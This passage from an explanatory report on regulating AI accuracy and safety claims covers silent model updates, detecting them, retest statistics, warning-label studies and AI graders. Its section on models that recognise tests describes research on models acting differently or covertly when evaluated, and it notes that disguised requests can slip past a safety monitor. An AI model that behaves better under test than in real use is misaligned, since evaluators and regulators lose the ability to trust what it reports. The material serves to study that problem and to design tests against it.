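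Size probably helped Boeing. It is one of only two major makers of large passenger jets and a leading defence contractor, and a conviction could have endangered its government contracts. California's DMV showed a similar concern when it softened Tesla's penalty. A smaller or less essential company can't expect as much leniency. The Justice Department does sometimes act on a breach. In 2023 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson pleaded guilty and paid more than $206 million after the department found that it had breached a deferred prosecution agreement over bribery.

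The expected fine of $4 million assumed that the regulator would always collect when it caught a relapse. If the firm believes the regulator would back down nine times in ten, the expected fine falls to $400,000, less than the $600,000 the firm earns by relapsing. With these numbers, the firm stays honest only if it expects the regulator to collect in more than 15% of the relapses it catches.

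## Judging compliance when a model changes with each update

A regulator can penalise a relapse only if it recognises one. Relapses are easy to recognise when the claim is a name such as "Autopilot", but much harder when the claim is about what software can do, because the company may change the software every few weeks without changing the advertisement. Apple, by contrast, advertised updates that it had not yet shipped.

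### Apple's "available now"

When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it put "available now" at the top of its web page for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Further down, the page described features that sorted notifications by priority, generated images and connected Siri to ChatGPT. Apple released these features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025.

In April 2025, the NAD, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Apple discontinue or modify claims that certain features were available (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Some of the features were available by then, but the NAD still found that Apple had lacked support for the claim when it first made it. Apple disagreed but said it would follow the recommendations. For features still to come, the NAD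 accepted the notice "available with a future software update", according to Mondaq.

Some promised Siri abilities, such as understanding what was on the user's screen and acting across several apps, did not arrive on schedule. During the inquiry Apple told the NAD about the delay, reworded its promotional material and permanently withdrew a video demonstration. The NAD therefore didn't review those claims, but it will treat them as if it had recommended ending them, so Apple can't bring them back by arguing that nobody ruled against them.

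Buyers sued over the Siri claims and in May 2026 asked a federal judge to approve a $250 million settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gave that approval on 17 July, without any finding that Apple had broken the law. The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. That period begins when Apple first presented the features and ends in the month when it delayed them. Buyers qualify because of what Apple was promising when they bought the phone, so a later update would not remove anyone from the class.

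Claimants should get $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim. At $25 each, the $250 million settlement would cover at most 10 million devices before lawyers' fees. The judge will consider final approval on 24 February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) treats the Apple lawsuit as a case about timing. A company needs support for a claim when it makes the claim, and a later update can't supply it. But a company that leaves a claim on its website is still making it. Workado's order, for example, requires evidence whenever the company repeats an accuracy claim. So a figure that was true at launch must still be true after each update if the company keeps publishing it.

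### How a true claim becomes false

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example now advertises "90% accurate" and measured that figure honestly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, to the system around it, and to the surface through which people reach it, such as an app. Any of these changes could make the 90% figure wrong.

The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Software developers who use DeepSeek's API (the connection that lets other programs send requests to a model) can request "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek kept that name while replacing the model behind it in ten documented releases over nineteen months.

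A company can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, to make answers less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic had already lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which limits how much work the model does before it answers, and had introduced a separate fault that it fixed on 10 April. Users complained for six weeks, but Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. The weights never changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, so Anthropic could truthfully have said throughout that customers were using the same model.

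Safety filters differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. If a filter blocks questions about drug doses, a doctor will get fewer correct answers even though the model hasn't changed.

Routing has a similar effect. Many services choose between several models for each question. Suppose the chatbot company sends 80% of questions to a model that scores 92% and the rest to a cheaper one that scores 82%. The overall score is 90%. If the company splits the questions evenly to save money, the score falls to 87%, although neither model has changed.

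An AI product's features can also vary by region. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the European Union only in spring 2025, months after their American launch. A chatbot may search the web in one country but not in another, so a performance figure measured in Texas may be wrong in Italy.

A company that builds on someone else's model can lose control over whether its claims stay true. ScaleUp's Nova AI depends on models that other companies update, and one of those updates could make ScaleUp's advertising false. An EU authority can order a trader to stop making a misleading claim without proving fault, so ScaleUp could not defend itself by saying that it had changed nothing.

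### Catching unannounced changes

A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave early evidence that chatbots change over time. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Those models are now long out of date. OpenAI had also openly labelled the versions as different, so the study couldn't show whether companies change a model without saying so.

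Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues later looked directly for unannounced changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and requested a reply of one token (a word or piece of a word). They recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates for that token.

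These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared each block of 24 replies with the block before it and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which several companies may host in slightly different forms. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six.

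The changes remain "suspected" because the researchers could not look inside the services. When they asked about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius refused to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from the text of its replies. It does not need log probabilities, which are available from only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The researchers search for short prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first words. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one word and sometimes with the other. After even a slight change to the model, one of the two words usually stops appearing.

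The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company had recorded redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares large samples of text generated on different dates, and suggests that software developers could share the cost through community-run observatories.

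These methods show that something changed and roughly when, but not whether the answers got worse. A regulator can still use them to save the expensive accuracy test for the days after an alarm and, if the company turns out to be in breach, to set a date from which to count daily penalties.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its API name stays the same. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the API version of ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 by having another AI model play a troubled user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. An earlier project had used the same 14 openings in August and found harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. By October the ratio had reversed.

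Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and the model's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised that it would stay the same. But a company that had published the October result in August would have been badly wrong, as would a critic who still cited the August result after October.

The same study found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. Most automated testing uses the API because it is cheaper, but a regulator that tested this way could misjudge a claim about the app.

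There is weaker evidence that companies change models with a fixed, dated name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from GPT-4o's August 2024 version in May and June 2026, and attributes them to an unannounced update. Each batch had only eight runs, and all eight June runs measured exactly zero, which a fault in the experimenters' set-up could also produce.

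Large changes also seem to happen only occasionally. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which several chatbots answered the same political questions every day for 30 days. For most of them, scores given 25 days apart differed only slightly more than scores given one day apart. Mistral's scores drifted much further, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. A regulator that tested once a year could miss such a change for months.

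### Four ways to judge an updated model

A regulator that accepts a corrected accuracy claim could choose among four rules for later versions:

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the claim to a dated version | The claim has one definite meaning | Customers may be using another version |
| Retest at every release | Finds a fall soon after the update | Somebody must define a release |
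| Fix the test procedure before release | The company can't choose a flattering test afterwards | The company can train for a known test |
| Sample the live service | Covers filters, routing and regional settings | Finds a fall only after customers meet it |

Under a dated-version rule, the company would advertise "90% accurate, version of 3 March 2026". AGCM could not apply this rule to DeepSeek, whose promise to reduce hallucinations is not tied to a version. The dated claim stays true after the company replaces the model, but a customer who reads it in October may reasonably assume that it describes the current product. The regulator would therefore have to limit how long the company can use the figure after replacing the model.

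The regulator also needs to know that the dated version is the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI developers with public APIs. All nine used dated or numbered names, but only one used its latest safety document to name the exact version it had evaluated, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version on sale was the same. None of the seven with a chatbot app disclosed which dated version the app was running. Replicate, a hosting company, already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a changed version gets a different code. A regulator could require a developer to register such a code and to keep the tested version for several years.

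Retesting at every release deals with the October customer's case, but it requires a definition of "release". Anthropic's instruction about wordiness did not involve a new model, so a rule covering only new models would have missed it. Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on the change: a company would record any change to prompts, filters or routing, update its documentation when outputs drift measurably, and repeat the full evaluation when abilities or refusals shift substantially. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and choosing real ones would be most of the work.

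*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that build on other developers' models, in which automatic tests would block an update until it met set standards. This would suit a company in ScaleUp's position if its supplier let it keep using the old version in the meantime. Five of the nine developers documented a way for customers to do so.

A fixed procedure sets the source of the questions, the grading method and the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version's results. An agreed procedure would have made it harder for Workado to rely on figures for academic text, and for Evolv to help remove negative findings from a supposedly independent report. It also lets an honest company know in advance what it has to do. But a company that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, so the procedure should specify how to choose the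 questions, and some of them should stay secret.

With live sampling, the regulator uses the product as a customer would, so it tests everything that affects the answer. Terms of service could discourage outside researchers from helping, since six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have clauses that might cover it. A company might also recognise the regulator's questions and give them special treatment, though ordinary-looking accounts and varied questions would make that harder.

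The regulator must also test models under different settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. The study deliberately damaged one small model, but a safety claim based on tests with reasoning on may not hold for customers who turn it off to save money.

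For an accuracy claim, the best arrangement is probably for the company to run a fixed test procedure at each release and for the regulator to sample the live product occasionally. The company bears most of the cost, and the regulator can check whether the product customers use matches the one the company tested. A date beside the advertised figure would also help, as long as the company can't use it to excuse an outdated number.

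### Medical devices that can change by agreement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to accept a "predetermined change control plan" when it reviews a device, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software.

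The manufacturer of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it for new models of scanner. In the plan it submits to the FDA, it would describe that change, the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the program, the scores the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and inform users. It would also assess the risks of the change and explain how the testing controls them. If the FDA accepts the plan and a retrained version meets the agreed scores, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the version falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to turn the program into a detector of brain tumours, because the device must keep its intended use.

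Consumer regulators could write something similar into a consent order or binding commitments. For example, DeepSeek could have promised not to offer a new model in Italy until it had tested below an agreed hallucination rate. The FDA has more power to insist on details, because a manufacturer that needs its approval can't sell the device without it, whereas a chatbot is already on the market when AGCM or the FTC opens a case.

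A medical device also has a defined purpose, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. A change plan would suit a claim such as "sorts customer emails with 95% accuracy" much better than "answers any question". Testing under the plan would also need to be quick, because a company won't wait a month for results before it rewrites a system prompt. Anthropic made its three harmful changes to Claude Code within about six weeks.

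The hardest case is a company that follows its plan and passes the agreed test but then fails the regulator's live sample. A cure period would make sense here because the company took the care the regulator asked for. The regulator could give it 60 days to repair the model or lower its claimed figure, and penalise it only if it did neither.

### Twenty updates and twenty tests

Repeated testing can also produce false accusations. Suppose the regulator tests the chatbot after each of 20 updates, and a version as good as advertised has a 5% chance of failing each test. If all 20 versions are as good as advertised and each test uses new questions, the chance that every version passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The regulator therefore has about a 64% chance of wrongly finding at least one breach. A company that updates its model every week would reach 20 updates in less than five months.

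The usual remedy for false alarms across 20 tests is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them, which allows each test 0.25%. The chance of at least one wrongful finding then falls to about 5%. But stricter tests miss more real breaches. By the standard approximation, a test that caught a given fall in accuracy 80% of the time now catches it about 37% of the time. To get back to 80%, the regulator needs a little more than twice as many questions.

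A second test is often cheaper. If a version fails at the 5% level, the regulator tests it again with new questions and finds a breach only if it fails both times. An honest company would fail both by chance 5% of 5% of the time, again 0.25%. The regulator would catch the same real fall 64% of the time and would need a second test for only about one in 20 honest updates.

The second test must use the same version of the model as the first to show that the first failure was a false alarm. If the company has replaced the model in the meantime, a pass shows only that customers now get what it advertised, which is enough for a cure.

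Companies can also exploit repeated testing. Suppose a version is below standard and has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the best result, it has a 67% chance of reporting a pass. A fixed procedure must therefore require the company to report every run.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

If a regulator allows for small variations by letting each version score up to half a point less than the one before it, a chatbot can fall well below its advertised accuracy without the company ever breaking the rule. A chatbot that starts at the advertised 90% and loses half a point with each update will score 80% after 20 updates, giving customers twice as many wrong answers as the advertisement suggests.

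The baseline therefore has to stay at the 90% the company advertised. With the same half-point allowance, the second update in this example would fail. The baseline can rise if the company advertises a higher figure, but a run of slightly worse versions must not lower it.

To use a fixed baseline, the regulator or the company has to keep more than the original score. Test questions gradually leak into training data, and a model may then score well on them without being any better at new ones. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh set. If the new version scores 90% on the permanent set and 86% on the fresh set, the fresh set may be harder. The regulator can check by running the original version on the fresh set too. If the original also scores 86%, the new version is probably no worse. This is another reason to make companies keep the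 version they tested.

The same person or AI system should grade the model's answers from before and after an update. Kaplan argues that an AI grader's biases largely cancel out when this is done. A regulator that switches to a better grader partway through should have it regrade the original version's answers. Kaplan also recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance.

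Lastly, the company may keep its score by having the chatbot answer fewer questions. *RADE* suggests counting how often the type of response changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. Suppose the original version answers all 1,000 test questions and gets 900 right. The new one refuses 60 of them, including 50 that the original got wrong, and answers the rest as before. It now gets 890 right out of 940, or almost 95%. That is above the advertised 90%, but customers get ten fewer correct answers and 60 refusals. A 6% change in the type of response isn't a breach in itself, and some customers may prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. The regulator should still check which questions the chatbot now refuses, and whether buyers would learn about the refusals from the claim "90% accurate".

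## Measuring whether a corrected claim is true

Retesting a chatbot after each update helps only if the test measures what the advertisement claims, and different claims need different tests. A regulator can check a claimed accuracy rate by grading a sample of the chatbot's answers. To judge a product name or a warning, it has to find out what people understand from it and do in response. To check a promise about precautions, it has to inspect the developer's records.

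### Asking buyers what a name means

California's DMV could test whether "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" still misleads buyers by showing Tesla's advertisement to a few hundred people who plan to buy a car and asking them what the driver has to do. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) explains to judges how to assess such a survey. The respondents should come from the group whose opinion matters, and neither they nor the interviewers should know who is paying for the survey.

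A pretest on 25 to 75 people shows whether they understand the questions. "Does the car drive itself?" is a poor question because some people would picture a motorway and others a city street. "May the driver read a book while the system is on?" is clearer. The survey should also discourage guessing, since people who noticed nothing tend to pick one of the listed answers anyway. Diamond and colleagues report that offering "don't know" as an option commonly raises the share who choose it by 20% to 25%.

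Even a well-worded survey needs a control group that sees the same advertisement without the disputed claim, because some people guess, agree with whatever the question suggests, or answer from what they already believe. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the people who had seen a label identifying a chatbot as AI remembered it, but 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also reported seeing one.

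The DMV could therefore show the advertisement to 200 people with Tesla's name and to another 200 with a neutral name, such as "Driver Assist". If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second thought the driver could read a book, the name would account for the difference of 18 percentage points. With groups of that size, the margin of error would put the difference between about 10 and 26 points.

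The choice of control can determine the result. If the DMV used "Autopilot" as the neutral name, it would subtract confusion that both names cause. If it removed half the advertisement as well as the name, it would attribute the effect of the missing text to the name. Andrews and Maronick (1995) discuss such trade-offs in the FTC's case against Stouffer Foods, which had advertised frozen meals as low in sodium.

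Tesla's own poll found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, but that figure also needs a control group's rate subtracted from it. Electrek doesn't say whether the poll had a control group. If a quarter of people shown a neutral name had given the same answers, the names would explain only about eight percentage points.

No statute sets the share of buyers who must be misled for a claim to count as deceptive. Under the FTC's policy, an interpretation of a claim can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. In lawsuits between competitors, courts have accepted figures of around 15% to 20%. These figures come from disputes over ordinary goods, and a regulator might reasonably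 worry about a smaller share when a misled buyer could crash a car.

### Whether warnings change what people do

AGCM assumed that clear warnings would help people treat chatbot answers with care. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning very similar to Mistral's. In their study, 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Some students also saw the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

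The trial was small enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the odds of switching without the researchers detecting it. Students in both groups also rarely followed the advice, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a much larger experiment on a different fault, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner labelling the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less, but they were no more willing to apologise and felt just as sure they were right.

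Some warnings help people judge AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions with advice from a language model that was wrong half the time. A fixed reminder to verify the advice helped them judge when to follow it on logic questions but not on quantity estimates, and it didn't significantly improve their final scores on either task. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports that telling people to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice helped in only one of four experiments.

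Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, because they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. So a warning that DeepSeek "often invents court cases" would probably protect its users better than a warning that it "may contain inaccuracies". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were harder to persuade after learning that a chatbot intended to persuade them.

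Confidence labels tell users how sure a chatbot is of an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which these labels slightly changed first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews, one user took "high confidence" to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so a company that added this label to correct a misleading claim could mislead users in a new way.

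In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a diagram tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. Hallucinations are more dangerous than visible errors because users often don't notice them. When Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, between 11% and 36% of them rated each inaccurate piece as accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, though the researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice.

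AGCM could test DeepSeek's banner with a similar experiment. Researchers would give several hundred Italians the same questions and plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers. They would show half the people the old English notice and half the new Italian one, then count how many in each group repeated the errors. Asking people whether they found the banner clear would not be enough, because the labels in Ibrahim's experiment changed opinions without changing behaviour.

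### From an advertised rate to a test

To test an accuracy or error rate, a regulator first has to define an error. Pieces' word "severe" and DeepSeek's undefined kinds of hallucination did not make clear what counted as one. The regulator also has to specify whether the rate applies to statements or whole answers. If a typical answer contains ten factual statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 9.6% of answers contain at least one error, so the company could accurately advertise either rate.

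A written guide with examples helps graders apply the definition consistently, and two people should grade some of the same answers to see how often they agree. Agreement can be low even among experts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models, by 29 specialists. Reviewers coded 46 of the benchmark papers twice, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

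Next, the test needs questions like the ones customers ask. Workado's academic texts did not match its customers' use in this way. The most direct way to get such questions is to draw a random sample from the chatbot's logs and remove personal details, but a simple random sample may contain too few of the questions that matter most. Suppose 5% of questions are medical and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong, against 4% of the rest. Its overall error rate of 4.8% hides the medical problem, and a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 medical questions. The tester can include extra medical questions, report their error rate separately, and give them their true 5% weight in the overall figure.

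The tester then chooses one model version to use throughout and copies the settings that customers get, including the system prompt, filters and reasoning effort. Because web search is optional in DeepSeek, the tester either runs separate tests with and without it or runs one test in which the share of searches matches real use. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester must also decide how many times to ask each one. For a given number of graded answers, the tester usually learns more from new questions than from repeats.

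The company should report the uncertainty along with the error rate. If graders find 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3.8% and 6.5%. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean's review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How many answers to grade

Proving a very low error rate takes a very large sample. Pieces advertised fewer than one severe error in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* summaries would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. So a company that grades 300,000 summaries and finds no severe errors can claim a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the rate to be ruled out gives approximately the same sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

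At two minutes per summary, grading 300,000 summaries takes 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. Two minutes is optimistic if the grader has to compare each summary with a patient's whole record. If the graders found a single severe error, the company would need about 474,000 graded summaries to support the same claim.

| What the test should show | Answers to grade | Hours at two minutes each |
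|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 in 100, no errors found | 300 | 10 |
| Error rate below 1 in 1,000, no errors found | 3,000 | 100 |
| Error rate below 1 in 100,000, no errors found | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall from 5% to 2.5% | 1,800 (900 per version) | 60 |
| Fall from 5% to 4.5% | 57,000 (28,500 per version) | 1,900 |

Casting doubt on a very low rate takes far less work than supporting it. If Pieces' true rate were one in 1,000, Texas would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error by reading 3,000 summaries. At the advertised rate, that chance would be about 3%. The state could therefore have built a strong case in about 100 hours, if it had access to the patients' records.

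Checking a promise to improve, like DeepSeek's, requires comparing two versions. The sample sizes in the table are for a regulator that accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Confirming that an error rate has halved from 5% to 2.5% takes 900 questions per version. Detecting a fall to 4.5% would take about thirty times as many, so a promise to "reduce" errors may be impractical to check if the reduction is small.

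### When the grader makes mistakes

Companies often use another language model as the grader, which makes large samples affordable but adds errors of its own. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. If the chatbot's true error rate is 5%, the grader reports:

0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 7.35%

If the company halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls by only about 30%, to 5.2%, and more than half of the answers the grader now flags are correct. The company also needs about 1,950 questions per version to show the improvement, more than twice as many as with a perfect grader.

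A regulator can undo the distortion if it knows how often the grader is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For error rates it reads:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, (7.35% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) gives 5%, the true error rate. People have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts to estimate the two grader rates, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. If they check 500 correct answers to estimate the 3% figure, the corrected error rate is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, however many answers the automated grader processes. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of answer needs more checking. When errors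 are rare, most of the checking should go to correct answers, because false flags distort the result more than missed errors do.

The grader's accuracy may also differ between versions of the chatbot. Suppose the new version writes longer answers, and the grader now wrongly flags 6% of the correct ones. The true error rate has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, but the grader flags 8.1% of all answers. If the regulator applies the old version's correction, it estimates an error rate of 5.9% and concludes that the chatbot has become worse.

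Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two real models on biology questions using an AI grader whose accuracy was barely above chance for one model and considerably higher for the other. When he used the same correction for grader error on both, one comparison came out confidently in the wrong direction. Kaplan's advice to use the same grader before and after an update is therefore sound only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both versions. The regulator should have people check a sample of the grades for each version.

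An automated grader can still greatly reduce the work needed to support a claim like Pieces'. To make up for the 10% of errors the grader misses, the company would need about 333,000 summaries. The grader would flag roughly 10,000 of them, which people could recheck in about 330 hours, compared with 10,000 hours without the grader. The saving depends on the 90% catch rate, which the company can't estimate from real severe errors if it has hardly any. It could plant known errors in copies of real summaries and count how many the grader finds, although invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

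### Benchmark scores and leaked questions

A company can avoid designing its own test by advertising a benchmark score. Bean and colleagues found that just over half of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A company can truthfully say that its model scored 90% on a "reasoning" benchmark and still mislead buyers about what the model can do for them.

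The questions may not be typical either. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, which deliberately uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle larger numbers. Only 17% of the benchmarks included any randomly selected questions.

Even if a model scores well alone, people using it may not do as well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study where members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. A claim that a model "identifies 95% of conditions" could therefore be true of the model alone but mislead a worried parent who uses it.

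Benchmarks also lose value when their questions enter a model's training data. About 38% of the benchmarks in Bean's review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and would get 80% of new ones right, it scores 86%. A regulator retesting an updated model can use fresh questions to expose the gap between 86% and 80%.

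### Models that recognise a test

A test is less useful if the product behaves differently while being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Language models often process test questions differently from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real use based on the model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. This does not show that the models behave differently when tested.

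Evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research by Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Other researchers found effects that varied in size and direction across models.

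A model's ability to recognise tests probably undermines accuracy claims less than safety claims. A model doesn't gain knowledge by recognising a test, although it might take more care over its answers. A claim such as "refuses to help with weapons" is harder to trust if the model refuses mainly when the question looks like a test. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

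Testers can use real, unaltered conversations from the logs so that the test looks real. But dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 includes one, a tester needs nine million conversations to collect 900 dangerous requests, and has to rely on an automated filter to find them. Testers can also alter the model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

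### Checking promises in the records

To check a promise that outside experts will test every model before release, an inspector needs a complete list of last year's releases and a test report for each, with a date and version number. If there were 12 releases and the developer has 11 reports, it has probably broken its promise. The inspector should compile the list from public announcements and the model names customers could request, because the developer's own list may leave out a release it didn't test.

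A report alone doesn't prove that a corrected claim is true, so the inspector should also see the model's raw answers, earlier drafts of the report and the correspondence with the outside experts. Such drafts and emails could have exposed Evolv's part in its supposedly independent report. The inspector can also interview staff to find out whether anyone read the results before the release.

The inspector can directly test precautions that work continuously, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous requests. If the inspector sends 60 dangerous requests from ordinary-looking accounts and the monitor catches all of them, the rule of three supports a claim that it catches more than 95% of similar requests. Attackers who disguise their requests may get past the monitor more often.

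### Who should measure

The developer can test a corrected claim at the lowest cost because it already has access to the logs, the exact model version and staff who know how the product fails. But it also benefits from a good result, and Workado's choice of academic texts shows how easily a company can settle on a flattering test. The developer's figures are most useful when it has to keep every answer and grade so that someone else can repeat the work.

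A paid auditor can see confidential material under contract and may have tested similar products for other clients. But an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer. The auditor would need the logs, the tested version, the unredacted records and the right to publish its findings without the developer's edits. Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin in 2028, will show how well auditing works for safety frameworks.

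Regulators can compel a developer to hand over documents, and the developer can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. They can also use a chatbot as ordinary customers, without special access. But they rarely have enough technical staff, and a regulator that designs and runs a test, then penalises a developer for failing it, will have to defend its statistics in court. Surveys suit regulators best, because a survey firm needs only the advertisement and a sample of buyers.

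A public institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, can hire specialists and keep a secret set of questions that it reuses across companies. Unlike a regulator, it does not have to justify a penalty. But it may depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, especially to model weights, and a critical report could make the next developer less willing. It would also have little reason to check the error rate of a company's hospital software while it has models capable of serious cyberattacks to test.

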